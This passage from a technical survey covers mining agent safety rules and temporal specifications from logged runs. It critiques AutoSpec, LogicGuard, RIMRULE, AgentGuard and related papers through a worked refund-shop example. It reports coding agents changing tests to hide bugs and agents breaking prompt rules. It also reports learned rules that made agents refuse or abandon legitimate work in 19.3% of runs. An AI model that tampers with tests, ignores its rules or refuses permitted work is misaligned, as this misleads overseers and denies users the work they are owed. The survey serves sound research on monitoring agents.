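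Roy, Pote and colleagues report a similar loss of order in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*. They compare whole policies, which determine how a program chooses its actions, instead of single runs. Their tool uses a probabilistic model of each policy to compute how likely a formula is to be true. In one test, the task was to reach campsite a and then campsite b on a slippery grid. The tool received some policies that did this reliably and others that often failed. From the larger samples, it learned a formula that requires the probability of reaching a to be above 0.94 and that of reaching b to be above 0.97. The formula separates the good policies from the bad ones but doesn't require a to come before b.

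Asking for a larger formula doesn't solve the problem either. The formula (¬R U V) ∧ (¬R U L) also has size 9 and separates the refund log, but it requires both checks in every run, including those without a refund. Correcting the labels is not enough. If the shop relabels run 4 as bad, the full policy, which has size 14, separates the runs, but the smallest separating formulas have size 4, and one of them is X X ¬R, "the third event is not a refund".

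Adding copies of the same runs to the log would change nothing, but adding a few different runs would help. Suppose the original log also contained the bad run C R V L M, in which the agent refunds before checking. Both X ¬C and F V ∧ F L are true of this run, so neither formula separates the good runs from the bad ones any longer. X(V ∨ L), "the second event is a check", does separate all nine runs, but only by accident. Adding the good run V C L R M, in which the confirmation comes second, would rule it out. (¬R U V) ∧ F L would still fit, although it allows the agent to look up the order after the refund. Adding the bad run V C R L M would exclude that formula.

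The last two runs are useful as a pair because they contain the same events and differ only in whether the lookup comes before or after the refund. A normal log may have no such pair, especially if the agent rarely makes that mistake. The shop would then have to create the missing run, for example with simulated tools.

### Correcting a rule by acting on it

Another way to get informative runs is to follow the mined rule and see what goes wrong. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) did this with FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. They began with two runs that reached the goal and two that ended in a hole. Each run recorded the coordinates of the player, the goal and three holes at every step.

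Their method first looks for functions that explain how the numbers change, such as adding 1 to a coordinate. It then turns these changes, and comparisons such as "the player is at the goal", into true-or-false statements for Bolt. How useful the mined formulas are depends heavily on the choice of statements. When the researchers instead encoded the coordinates as binary digits, the miner returned formulas such as "eventually, digit 1 of x is true", which separate the runs but don't explain how they differ.

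The smallest separating formula was often "the player eventually reaches the goal", which doesn't mention the holes. Kouteili and colleagues therefore changed the search to look for two formulas, a goal of the form F ψ and a restriction of the form G φ. From the four runs, the miner found the correct goal and a spurious restriction that the player never moves up. This restriction was true of both successful runs and false of both failures, but it had nothing to do with the holes.

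A controller built automatically from the two formulas went straight down and fell into a hole. With this run added to the bad examples, the miner returned a restriction that covered only two of the three holes. The next controller fell into the third hole. With that run added too, the miner returned the correct rule.

The method used 12 good and 12 bad runs from a single board and won on all 50 test boards, which had the holes and the goal in new positions. The mined rule compares the player's position with those of the holes, so it still applies when the holes are in different places.

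The method did worse in CliffWalking, a game where the player must walk around a cliff. Rules mined from one board led to wins on only 17 of 50 other boards, and using 20 training samples instead of 4 made no difference. The cliff on the training board was one row high, so a rule about the bottom row worked as well there as a rule about the cliff. When the training boards varied in size and cliff height, the mined rules led to wins on all 50.

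A fall in a game does no harm, and the game automatically marks the run as failed. If the shop let its agent act on X ¬C, it might lose real money, and somebody would still have to recognise the bad refund. The shop could use the same procedure safely only in a simulation.

### Errors in labels and events

If a formula has to fit every run, one wrong label can exclude the intended rule, as run 4's label does. Raha and colleagues therefore also let Scarlet accept formulas that misclassify a limited share of the runs. For the refund log, a limit of one run in eight would admit the full policy, which misclassifies only run 4. But F V, which has size 2, also misclassifies only one run (run 8). A search for the smallest formula would return F V or F L instead of the full policy.

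Tolerating errors can never make the smallest acceptable formula larger, since every formula that fits all the runs remains acceptable. It stops a miner from adding conditions just to fit a few wrong labels, but it doesn't recover a condition that a wrong label has hidden.

The events may also be wrong, for instance because a language model mislabelled a step. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) handles such errors by listing, for each recorded run, all the runs that differ from it in at most k true-or-false values. The learned formula has to fit at least one run, not necessarily the recorded one, in all but a limited share of the lists.

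Fahim and colleagues tested the method by generating runs from known formulas and changing some of the values. In one test, the original rule for a heating and cooling system was "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". In three of four cases, the method learned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the implication and drops the temperature and the delay. The corresponding mistake at the shop would be to learn "every identity check leads to a refund" instead of "every refund follows an identity check".

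The researchers also tried six common types of formula. None of the learned formulas was equivalent to the original, although several were closer than those learned by Flie, which assumes that the events are correct. When the original was G ¬x, "x never happens", the new method learned ¬x, "x doesn't happen at the first step", while Flie learned G x, "x always happens". The results suggest that the method improves on Flie when events are unreliable, but they don't show that it recovers the intended rule.

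Users can also require the formula to mention certain events. Fahim and colleagues added this option to Flie, and it improved Flie's results. For the refund log, users might require R because the policy is about refunds. The miner could then return X(C → R), "if the second event is a confirmation, it is a refund", which means the same as X ¬C because one event can't be both.

### AutoSpec: revising rules that experts wrote

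The methods so far build a formula from scratch. A miner that starts from an existing rule has fewer ways to return a formula that fits the runs only by chance. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to agents' safety rules in *AUTOSPEC*. Their system, AutoSpec, takes the existing rules, runs labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain, such as whether a command deletes files or whether a robot is near a danger zone.

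An AutoSpec rule describes what is dangerous, so it works in the opposite direction to the formulas above. It lists predicates that must be true or false of an event, and it fires if a single event meets all these conditions. AutoSpec classifies a run as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events. It improves the rules in a loop:

1. It applies the current rules to all the labelled runs and collects the counterexamples, which are false alarms and missed unsafe runs.
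2. It looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of the missed runs and of none of the false alarms. For this it uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples.
3. It uses these predicates to propose changes to the rules.
4. It scores each proposal on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it improves the score. Otherwise it stops.

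The score is F1, and ties go first to the proposal with the higher precision. Here precision is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that the rules flag. AutoSpec has four edit operators:

| Operator | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | adds a condition to a rule | fewer false alarms |
| AddException | adds a condition that must be false | fewer false alarms |
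| Relax | removes a condition | fewer missed runs |
| AddDisjunct | adds another rule | fewer missed runs |

AutoSpec can combine several edits in one proposal, because a change that catches a missed run may cause new false alarms.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with a rule that flags every network call, applied to 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs. The rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that download software with a package manager, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. It then finds an unsafe script that sends out credentials in a way the network predicate doesn't recognise, and adds a second rule that flags scripts that read credentials and contact an external host.

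The exception fits the runs, but the fit might be accidental. The exception also permits a script that uses a package manager to download malicious software, and nothing leads AutoSpec to avoid this unless the labelled runs include such a script. Even when AutoSpec starts from an expert's rule, the parts it adds can fit the runs by accident.

The second rule has a different problem, which is that it wouldn't fire on the script in the example. Ma and colleagues define a rule so that all its conditions must be true of the same event, but the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the host at another.

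AutoSpec has no temporal operators that could connect the two steps. For the same reason, it couldn't use tool names to separate the good runs in the refund log from the bad ones. Every event in runs 7 and 8 also occurs in a good run, so any rule that fires on one of the bad runs also fires on a good one. Ma and colleagues note that a predicate can take earlier events into account. With a predicate for "no identity check so far", AutoSpec could flag the refund in run 7. But somebody would first have to suspect that the identity check matters and write that predicate.

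### How well AutoSpec works

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 human-labelled runs. Agents that execute Python code produced 191 of them (91 unsafe), and simulated household robots produced the other 100 (52 unsafe). The code runs averaged only 1.4 events and the robot runs 5.1, so the data contain few of the long sequences for which temporal rules are most useful.

The main comparison includes the original expert rules, a language model that classified runs after seeing five examples of each class, and two versions of the search without inductive logic programming:

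| Method | Code: precision | Code: recall | Code: F1 | Robots: precision | Robots: recall | Robots: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| Predicates ranked by coverage | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
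| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The expert rules raised many false alarms on code and missed about two thirds of the unsafe robot runs. AutoSpec corrected both problems in four rounds for code and five for robots.

However, the scores in this table are probably higher than they would be on new runs. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on runs held out from the search. But AutoSpec missed three unsafe robot runs at a recall of 0.942, so the test contained 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe robot run in the dataset. In both domains, AutoSpec's F1 also equals the score that the paper reports elsewhere for the runs AutoSpec learned from.

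The code results are also inconsistent about the number of unsafe runs in the test. AutoSpec's precision and two false alarms imply 48, while the figures for each of the other methods imply 38. The methods were therefore not all compared on the same runs, so the differences between them are hard to interpret.

The origin of the code runs may also have made the task easier. The unsafe runs came from an existing benchmark, but a language model generated the safe ones under instructions to imitate the unsafe categories without triggering the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so the instructions helped create the difference it had to find. Some difficulty remained, since the expert rules still raised 31 false alarms. But real users wouldn't be trying to avoid the predicates, and some of their safe commands would trigger them.

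A separate experiment gives a better estimate of how the rules perform on new tasks. Ma and colleagues learned rules from a random 70% of the tasks in each domain and tested them on the other 30%. On the new tasks, F1 was 0.957 for code (precision 1.000, recall 0.917) and 0.842 for robots (precision 0.800, recall 0.889). The robot test had only about 30 runs, so classifying a few of them differently would change its score noticeably.

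These figures are still much better than those of the expert rules in the main table. On robot runs, AutoSpec's score of 0.842 is lower than the language model's 0.881, although the two scores come from different sets of runs. AutoSpec's rules have the advantage that people can read and edit them, and practitioners in a small study preferred them for this reason. Even with this split, the new safe code runs came from the same language model, under the same instructions, as the ones AutoSpec learned from.

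## Rules proposed by a language model that reads the runs

A template miner can only fill in blanks, and AutoSpec can only combine predicates that somebody has put in its library. A language model has neither limit. Given run 7 of the refund log, L C R M, it could simply write "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund". Systems that work this way usually follow four steps:

1. Someone selects the runs, often only failed ones.
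2. A language model reads them and writes candidate rules, in plain language or in logic.
3. The system merges overlapping candidates and removes those that fail some check.
4. It gives the remaining rules to the agent, or to a program that checks the agent's actions.

Language models can easily produce candidate rules, so checking the rules matters most, and systems differ in when and how they do it. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) tests most rules only once they are in use. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the failed task with the new rule before accepting it. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compares each rule with a list of criteria but doesn't try it out first.

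### LogicGuard: temporal laws for Minecraft

LogicGuard uses two language models. The actor chooses the agent's next action. The critic reads complete runs and writes laws of the form G(condition → X action), which restrict the actor from then on. A run alternates between observations and actions, so X refers to the action that follows an observation. For example, one law forbids crafting a wooden pickaxe if the player already has one.

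LogicGuard has four safeguards against bad laws and bad actions:

- The critic may only use conditions that occurred in a run.
- An automaton checks each action before the agent takes it. If the action breaks a law, the actor receives an explanation and has to choose again.
- If the actor runs into the same law too often, the program removes the law.
- If the laws leave no permitted action, the program falls back on a few hand-written ones, and the critic later rewrites those in conflict.

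In the video game Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond first has to make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one and then an iron one. With the laws, an agent obtained the diamond in all five runs, after 35.8 actions on average. Without them, it succeeded in four of five runs and needed 45.5 actions. With the laws, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72% with the laws. But the critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, and Gokhale and colleagues don't compare the result with that of an agent that retried failed tasks without laws. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

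It is also unclear how much the Minecraft laws depend on the runs. The critic is prompted to give the basic steps needed to mine a diamond and laws that guide the agent along them. The prompt also lists the pickaxe that each material requires. Minecraft is well documented, so the model could probably have written many of the laws without any runs. SayCan, one of the two planners that served as actor, didn't make even a wooden tool in its five runs without laws, yet its laws cover every stage up to the search for diamonds. Some of these laws may come from a second round of runs, after the first laws had already helped.

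A law can pass the check that its condition occurred in the log even if it has no basis in the runs or the policy. Suppose a critic proposes that the shop's agent may not issue a refund without a manager's approval, written G(¬approved → X ¬R). No run in the refund log contains an approval, so the condition "not approved" is true throughout and the law passes, although managers appear in neither the runs nor the policy.

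Gokhale and colleagues argue that a run of N steps can yield at most N laws, but their proof counts only one condition per recorded state. A state with 30 true-or-false observations, as in their Minecraft experiment, satisfies more than a billion conditions, because a condition can include or omit each observation.

The law about managers would block every refund until the program removed it for blocking the actor too often. Removing laws this way makes sense for advice on efficiency, but the program would also remove a law requiring an identity check if the agent kept trying to skip the check.

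A law can also differ from its explanation. According to the explanation of one SayCan law, an agent that has an iron pickaxe but hasn't equipped it should equip it. But the formula applies only if the agent also has fewer than two sticks. This condition may be an accident of one run, since making the pickaxe uses up two sticks, or the critic may have added it to resolve a conflict between laws.

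### RIMRULE: learning from corrected failures

Gao and colleagues start with questions that a model failed to answer with the available tools. For each question, they have the failed run and a correct one. A language model compares the two runs, looks for the reasoning error that caused the failure, and writes an if–then rule that leaves out the question's names. In one case, the agent asked a tool for a prince's maternal grandfather and got no data. Under the resulting rule, the agent looks up the intermediate relatives first.

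RIMRULE then adds the rule to the prompt and repeats the question. It keeps the rule only if the rule is short, has the right form and improves the result. At the shop, this check would probably reject "send an email after every refund", because an email doesn't change whether the right person gets the right amount. But RIMRULE wouldn't help the shop find the confirmation rule. Run 4 counts as a success without a confirmation, so RIMRULE would never read that run.

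The next check applies to the whole set of rules. It uses the minimum description length principle, which favours a short set of rules that still explains the data well. For n failures, of which the rules correct k, RIMRULE minimises

α Σ ℓ(r) − [k log₂(k/n) + (n − k) log₂(1 − k/n)].

Here ℓ(r) is the length of rule r in a standard notation, and α sets how much length matters. The program repeatedly deletes a rule, or extends one from a single tool to a category of tools, if this lowers the total.

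If the rules correct 80 of 100 failures, the second part of the formula is 72.2 bits. If deleting a rule reduces the number of corrected failures to 70, the second part rises to 88.1 bits, so the deletion lowers the total only if the rule's weighted length is more than 15.9.

The formula has a flaw, however, because it gives the same result for k and n − k. Correcting 20 failures also adds 72.2 bits, and correcting only 10 adds 46.9. If the rules correct fewer than half of the failures, the formula rewards deleting useful ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting no failures would minimise this part of the formula, but argue that the program never reaches that point because it starts from rules that already work well. Applying the formula to another log requires checking that this is true there too.

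The main experiment used Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. ToolHop consists of questions that need several tool calls, and most of the BFCL questions test whether a model selects the right tool for a single request:

| Rules in use | ToolHop: rules | ToolHop: accuracy | BFCL: rules | BFCL: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.5% | 0 | 50.1% |
| All candidates | 72 | 27.6% | 151 | 54.8% |
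| After pruning by description length | 67 | 31.1% | 121 | 56.6% |

When a language model merged the candidates without this measure, accuracy was only 27.5% on ToolHop and 52.1% on BFCL. On ToolHop, pruning helped more than adding the 72 rules had, but the test had only 70 questions and the standard deviations were about 1.3 points.

Some contradictory rules remained. Under one ToolHop rule, the agent must look up a relationship such as "paternal grandfather" directly, while under another it must go through each intermediate relative in turn. RIMRULE marks both as mandatory. Each rule may have helped with the question it came from, if only one of the questions came with a tool for looking up grandparents, but neither rule is limited to cases where such a tool is or isn't available.

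RIMRULE also needs a correct run for every failure. For run 7, somebody at the shop would have to supply a permitted sequence such as V L C R M. The requirement to check identities would then come from that person, and the model would only put it into words.

### AgentGuard: 15 rules from 461 failures

Dai and Wang built AgentGuard from documented failures of coding agents. In each failed run, reviewers had already marked one abnormal action, such as changing a test to hide a bug. AgentGuard summarises what led to the action and what followed, and turns this into a rule with five fields. The table shows their example and an invented one for the shop:

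| Field | Content | Coding example | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | the situation | a test exposes a bug in the source code | a customer asks for a refund |
| DoNot | the action to avoid | change the test so that it passes | pay without a confirmation |
| Unless | the exception | the task explicitly asks for a corrected test | the shop has recalled the product |
| Instead | a safe alternative | fix the code and rerun the test | ask the customer to confirm |
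| ApplyAt | the stage of the task | editing and validation | payment |

A failed run can show that an action was wrong in one situation, but not when the same action would be right. The exception therefore has to come from the wording of the task or from general knowledge. Nothing in the refund log suggests an exception for recalled products.

AgentGuard combines duplicate rules, absorbs a specific rule into a general one if this doesn't forbid any additional legitimate work, and keeps rules apart or narrows their conditions when they prescribe different responses to the same action. Each remaining rule must be based on evidence from a run, apply to something the agent can observe before acting, offer a clear alternative and not interfere with legitimate work. AgentGuard links each rule to its evidence.

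This process produced 15 rules from 461 failed runs across 282 tasks. The agent first identifies the type of work, such as running commands or changing files, and then loads only the relevant rules.

Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 other tasks. They ran Claude Code with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 three times per task with the rules and three times without, for 600 runs in total:

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
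|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work done | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

A run is fully successful only if the agent finishes the legitimate work, handles the adversarial step correctly and does nothing abnormal. The rate of full success could therefore rise even though the rate of finishing the legitimate work fell by seven points. That decrease is small enough to be due to chance, but the increase in refusals is too large for that. AgentGuard learned only from failures and did not count how many good runs a rule would have obstructed, which may be one reason for the refusals.

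Every task contained one step designed to provoke abnormal behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The 69% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary use, and the experiment doesn't show how often the rules would cause refusals in tasks without such a step. All the tests also used the same code repository, and the reviewers could see which runs had the rules.

AgentGuard adds text to the prompt and can't block an action. On 33 of the 100 tasks, abnormal behaviour occurred both with and without the rules. The effect of such text also varies between agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) concludes that a rules file behaved like advice in a test with four coding agents. The file lowered one agent's score on hidden tests by a third and changed the others' scores by less than 2.5 points. In the same study, a separate program that could refuse actions stopped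 all five attempts to cross a boundary.

### Too specific or too abstract

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) had GPT-5 write rules without reading any runs. They gave it a description of an agent and its tools, three hand-written rules as examples and some risky tasks. Each rule GPT-5 wrote names a tool, describes an incident to look for after the tool has run and prescribes a remedy. Nobody corrected the rules before the test.

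The rules proposed by the language model detected 84.6% of 557 incidents caused by a coding agent, 96.0% of 149 caused by a simulated household robot and 88.6% of 44 caused by an agent that operates a web browser. These rates don't measure false alarms on safe tasks. Xiao and colleagues found no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but they tested rules written by people.

Some of the generated rules were too specific. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave misses other dangerous objects. Others were too abstract, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which doesn't identify the dangerous action and causes more false alarms. Some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a file after the agent had deleted it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct generated rules.

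AIR also generates rules from individual incidents to block similar actions in future. In the paper's example, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected directory, and the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user folders. A single incident isn't enough to tell which details matter, so this rule would block copies of many harmless system files and miss sensitive files stored elsewhere.

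### Rules from the model's general knowledge

A model can write effective rules without seeing any runs, so an improvement in the agent's behaviour doesn't show that the runs contributed to the rules. Several of AgentGuard's 15 rules are familiar advice, such as diagnosing an error before retrying a failed command. To measure what the runs add, an experiment would have to compare rules written from the runs with rules the same model wrote without seeing them. The experiments with LogicGuard, RIMRULE and AgentGuard had no such comparison.

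General knowledge is also the main advantage of this approach. Counting alone couldn't keep the shop's identity check and exclude the email habit, because the habit had higher confidence. A model trained on many descriptions of customer service would probably treat the check as a requirement and the email as a courtesy, which happens to be correct for this shop.

But the same knowledge is about shops in general. The model might propose that refunds must go back to the original method of payment, which the shop may well want, although no event in the log records where the money went. Because many companies require a manager to approve every refund, the model might also propose that rule, which would look equally reasonable even if nobody at this shop has ever wanted it.

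In AgentPex, Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by telling the model to extract only rules stated directly in the prompt or the tool descriptions, but this also excludes unwritten rules.

The shop could estimate the influence of general knowledge by asking the model for rules before showing it any runs. Any rule that the model proposes both before and after reading the runs may come entirely from general knowledge. The shop could also replace the event names with meaningless codes. General knowledge would then be of little use, and the model would have to rely on the same regularities as a template miner, including the email.

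### Linking rules to runs

Linking each rule to the runs behind it lets a reviewer or a program check the evidence. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) uses separate language-model agents to propose hypotheses and to test them. Agents called scouts read a sample of runs and propose hypotheses about the agent's behaviour. Each investigator then tests one hypothesis on all or much of the collection, marks it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and reports how common the pattern is, with run identifiers and quotations. This prevents a model from citing a few runs that fit a hypothesis and ignoring many more that don't.

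The shop could test the rule about managers in the same way. Let A be a manager's approval. In the refund log, the rule ¬R W A has support 7, because seven runs contain a refund, and confidence 0, because none of them contains an approval. The rule therefore doesn't describe what the agent does, but these counts don't show whether nobody at the shop wants approvals or the agent has always ignored a real requirement. If the rule covered only refunds above €500 and the log contained no such refunds, its support would be 0 and the runs would provide no evidence for or against it.

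Manglik and colleagues found that models sometimes invent references to runs, though less often when the identifiers are short. A program can easily detect an identifier that doesn't exist, but it can't easily detect when a real run fails to support the claim.

Omissions are harder to link, because a skipped step, such as an identity check, leaves no passage to quote. The scouts' instructions suggest imagining the text an agent would have produced if it had taken the step, searching for it, and comparing the runs that contain it with those that don't. This method requires someone to suspect beforehand which step is missing.

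More evidence doesn't necessarily make a finding more convincing. Twelve experts rated 23 findings from Insights Generator and a simpler system on a scale from 1 to 5. Insights Generator scored 0.06 higher for evidence and 0.14 lower for correctness, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experts also agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

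Even an accurate link to the log shows only what the agent did, not whether it was required to do it. For example, all seven refunds in the log support the rule about emails, but that rule could still describe a habit.

Linking a rule to a run doesn't establish that anyone intended the rule, as an example from *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows. *SHE* revises an agent's safety rules after failed runs. Each change must cite evidence from a run and pass a check for unjustified restrictions, and the system accepts it only if it improves safety on repeated tasks without making the agent less useful. In one run, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app on a phone, and the agent searched for apps, opened one and tried to install it. From this run the system derived a rule that an agent may recommend apps but must leave the installation to the user.

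In the run, the agent tried to install an app, as the user had asked. The judgment that this was wrong comes from the benchmark's safety target, which forbids agents from installing apps for users. Repeating the tasks can't show whether people want this ban, because the score already treats installation as unsafe. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 both wrote the changes and judged the runs, so any bias it has about what agents should do could affect both the rule and its test.

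## Testing whether a mined rule is intended or only a habit

In the refund log, the email after every refund is a habit, meaning a regularity in the runs that nobody requires. This is easy to see because the log came with a written policy. Teams mining real logs seldom have a complete policy to compare with, so they need other evidence of what people intended.

### Why runs alone cannot settle the question

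Two shops may use the same agent and serve the same customers, but only one requires an email after every refund, because its accountants need the record. The other has never considered the matter. The agent sends the email in both shops, so their logs are identical. A miner that receives only the log must return the same rules for both, so it will be wrong about what one of them requires. Even a record of everything the agent will ever do would not show whether the email was required.

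More runs do help with a narrower question, which is how often the agent breaks a rule. If it does so in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If 300 independent runs contain no violation, the violation rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. *Agentic AI Process Observability* uses the same calculation to show that a developer needs more than 298 runs to be 95% sure of seeing a branch that 1% of runs take.

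Only runs that include a refund can test a rule about refunds. The refund log has seven, so although the email rule has no violations, the agent might still leave out the email after as many as 35% of refunds. With 300 refunds, each followed by an email, the shop could expect the agent to send one at least 99% of the time under the same conditions, but it still wouldn't know whether the agent is required to. And if the agents copy from each other, as in Vaid's experiments on cheating, 300 runs may amount to far fewer independent ones.

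### When common behaviour is evidence of intention

The usual reply is that people correct systems that misbehave, so their intentions shape the behaviour that remains. If an agent paid refunds to impostors, the shop would lose money and change the prompt. A pattern that survives a year of such corrections is unlikely to be a serious mistake.

This argument supports a weaker conclusion. Correction removes behaviour that somebody objects to, so it leaves harmless habits in place, and nobody objects to the emails. Behaviour that is still common after a long period of correction is probably permitted, but not necessarily required.

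With agents, even the weaker conclusion depends on three conditions. Someone must have been reviewing the procedure, because a shop that only checks where the money went would not object to run 4. The danger the rule guards against must also have come up, since a missing identity check does no harm until an impostor asks for a refund. And the corrections must have been made to the agent that produced the log, with the same model and prompt.

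Where nobody has made such corrections, the common behaviour can be a violation. In *AGENTEST*, Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents from τ²-bench, whose prompts forbid them to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke this rule in 69.3% of the tests with an ordinary simulated customer. A miner that took the most common behaviour as the rule would have inferred the opposite of what the prompt says.

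### Where habits come from

The harness can force events into a sequence. If the shop's refund tool needs an amount that only the order lookup returns, L will come before R whether or not anyone intended that sequence. The harness might also send the email itself. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from four models' runs, and it fits all four models, which suggests that much of the sequence in agents' runs comes from tools, tasks and prompts.

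Some habits also come from the model. With the same prompts and tools, agents that used Qwen-3.8-Flash broke the rule about turns in 32.2% of the tests, less than half as often as those that used DeepSeek.

The mix of tasks is easier to overlook. Quan and colleagues first tested each of 504 rules once, with a cooperative customer who stated the request and answered questions. Apart from the rule about turns, which they left out of the count, the DeepSeek agents broke only 6 of the rules. Two further rounds used more difficult customers. Some agreed to a change before the agent had listed the details, and others asked for changes to someone else's booking. The number of broken rules rose to 89.

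Part of that increase comes from testing each rule three times instead of once. But the share of runs that exposed a violation also rose, from 1.2% in the first round to 7.7% over all three. A log of easy conversations would have made the agents look much more reliable than they were. Such a log can't be used to tell whether an agent would still follow a rule under pressure.

### False alarms in ordinary programs

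A monitor that treats habits as rules raises false alarms. *How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) measured how many by running the tests of 200 open-source Java projects while a monitor checked 182 hand-written rules and 17 mined ones about the use of Java's standard library. The researchers inspected a selection of the violations and reported the apparent bugs to the projects' developers, who accepted most of them.

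The counts below come from Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues' longer account of the study, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*. The counts exclude 22 violations that the researchers could not classify.

| Rules | Violations classified | False alarms | Real bugs | Rules that found a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 640 | 530 (82.8%) | 110 | 11 of 182 |
| Mined | 190 | 186 (97.9%) | 4 | 3 of 17 |

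The mined rules performed this badly even though the researchers had already removed the worst ones. They dropped 206 of the original 223, for reasons such as a rule being too large to understand or imposing an order on unrelated calls. Hand-written rules also found three of the four bugs that the mined rules found.

People had written the other 182 rules from the official documentation, so a false alarm doesn't prove that a rule is a habit. One of these rules, a standard example in research on mining, requires a program to call `hasNext`, which checks whether a list has another element, before it calls `next` to fetch one. It caused 150 false alarms and found 4 real bugs. A program needs to make sure that there is another element, and `hasNext` is the most common way to do so, but programs often use other ways, such as checking that the list isn't empty. A very similar mined rule had a false-alarm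 rate of 98%.

The shop could have the same problem with V. If a customer has already logged in, the agent may know who is asking without calling the verification tool, and ¬R W V would raise an alarm over a harmless refund. The shop intends the agent to know the customer's identity, but the miner can only express this as a call to one tool.

These percentages may not hold for agents. All the projects passed their tests, so they probably had few bugs left to find. Agents often break their rules even in successful runs, so a larger share of the alarms could be real. The researchers also sampled the mined rules' violations in proportion to how many each rule produced, which gives noisy rules more weight. In a repeat on 18 larger projects, about 86% of the hand-written rules' violations were false alarms, but the repeat included no mined rules.

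Seven earlier papers surveyed by Legunsen and colleagues had reported lower rates, between 0% and 73.9%. The 0% figure comes from *Leveraging test generation and specification mining for automated bug detection* (2012), in which Pradel and Gross generated tests instead of relying on existing ones. Most of these evaluations used small sets of programs, and researchers reported bugs to the developers in only two of the surveyed papers.

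### Trusting some runs more than others

Le Goues and Weimer, in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (2009), tried to avoid false rules by giving more weight to trustworthy code. Their miner looks for rules of the form "b must follow a". It estimates, among other things, how often a piece of code runs, how recently it changed, how readable it is and whether it is a copy of other code. A statistical model combines these features with the usual counts. The miner can either balance finding many rules against avoiding false ones, or aim only for precision.

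| Miner | Real rules | False rules | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC (earlier) | 13 | 2,508 | 99% |
| WN (earlier) | 68 | 567 | 89% |
| Weighted, balanced | 49 | 107 | 69% |
| Weighted, precise | 20 | 1 | 5% |

The 5% in the table is the share of rules that were false, so it isn't comparable with the 97.9% from Legunsen and colleagues, which is the share of violations that were false. A single false rule can cause hundreds of false alarms. The precise setting also missed many real rules, finding 20 where WN found 68. In a later version, *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*, Le Goues and Weimer report false-positive rates of 63% and 3% for the two settings, on more than 1.5 million lines of code.

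The best predictor was how often the code would run, followed by whether it was a copy. The author's share of the project's changes had no measurable effect. Le Goues and Weimer argue that seeing one call follow another in ten copies of the same fragment is not ten times the evidence for a rule.

A team could similarly give less weight to runs in which its agent reused another agent's notes, or to runs from the first days after a prompt change. But Le Goues and Weimer learned their weights from rules that people had already judged, and the team would need such judgments for its own agent. Weighting also can't remove a habit that the trustworthy runs share, such as the email that probably ends even the shop's most carefully supervised runs.

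### Comparing mined rules with prompts and documents

If a mined rule also appears in the prompt, somebody probably intended it. To check this, the shop needs a list of the rules in its documents. AgenTest, built by Quan and colleagues, produces one without using logs. A language model extracts rules from the prompt and the tool definitions, then adds others that are probably normal for the business. AgenTest removes duplicates, drops added rules that depend on concepts missing from the agent's environment, and splits the remaining rules into specific situations. For example, if an airline allows cancellation under any of four conditions, AgenTest writes a separate rule for each condition and further rules for the cases in which the agent must refuse.

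This produced 551 rules for three customer-service agents. Human annotators judged 88.0% of the rules correct. All the rules from tool definitions were correct, as were 91.2% of those from prompts and 80.6% of those from the model's general knowledge. Of the 66 incorrect rules, 30 had no support in their source, including one that banned post-office-box addresses. Another 19 contradicted the prompt or the tool documentation, and 17 left out a condition.

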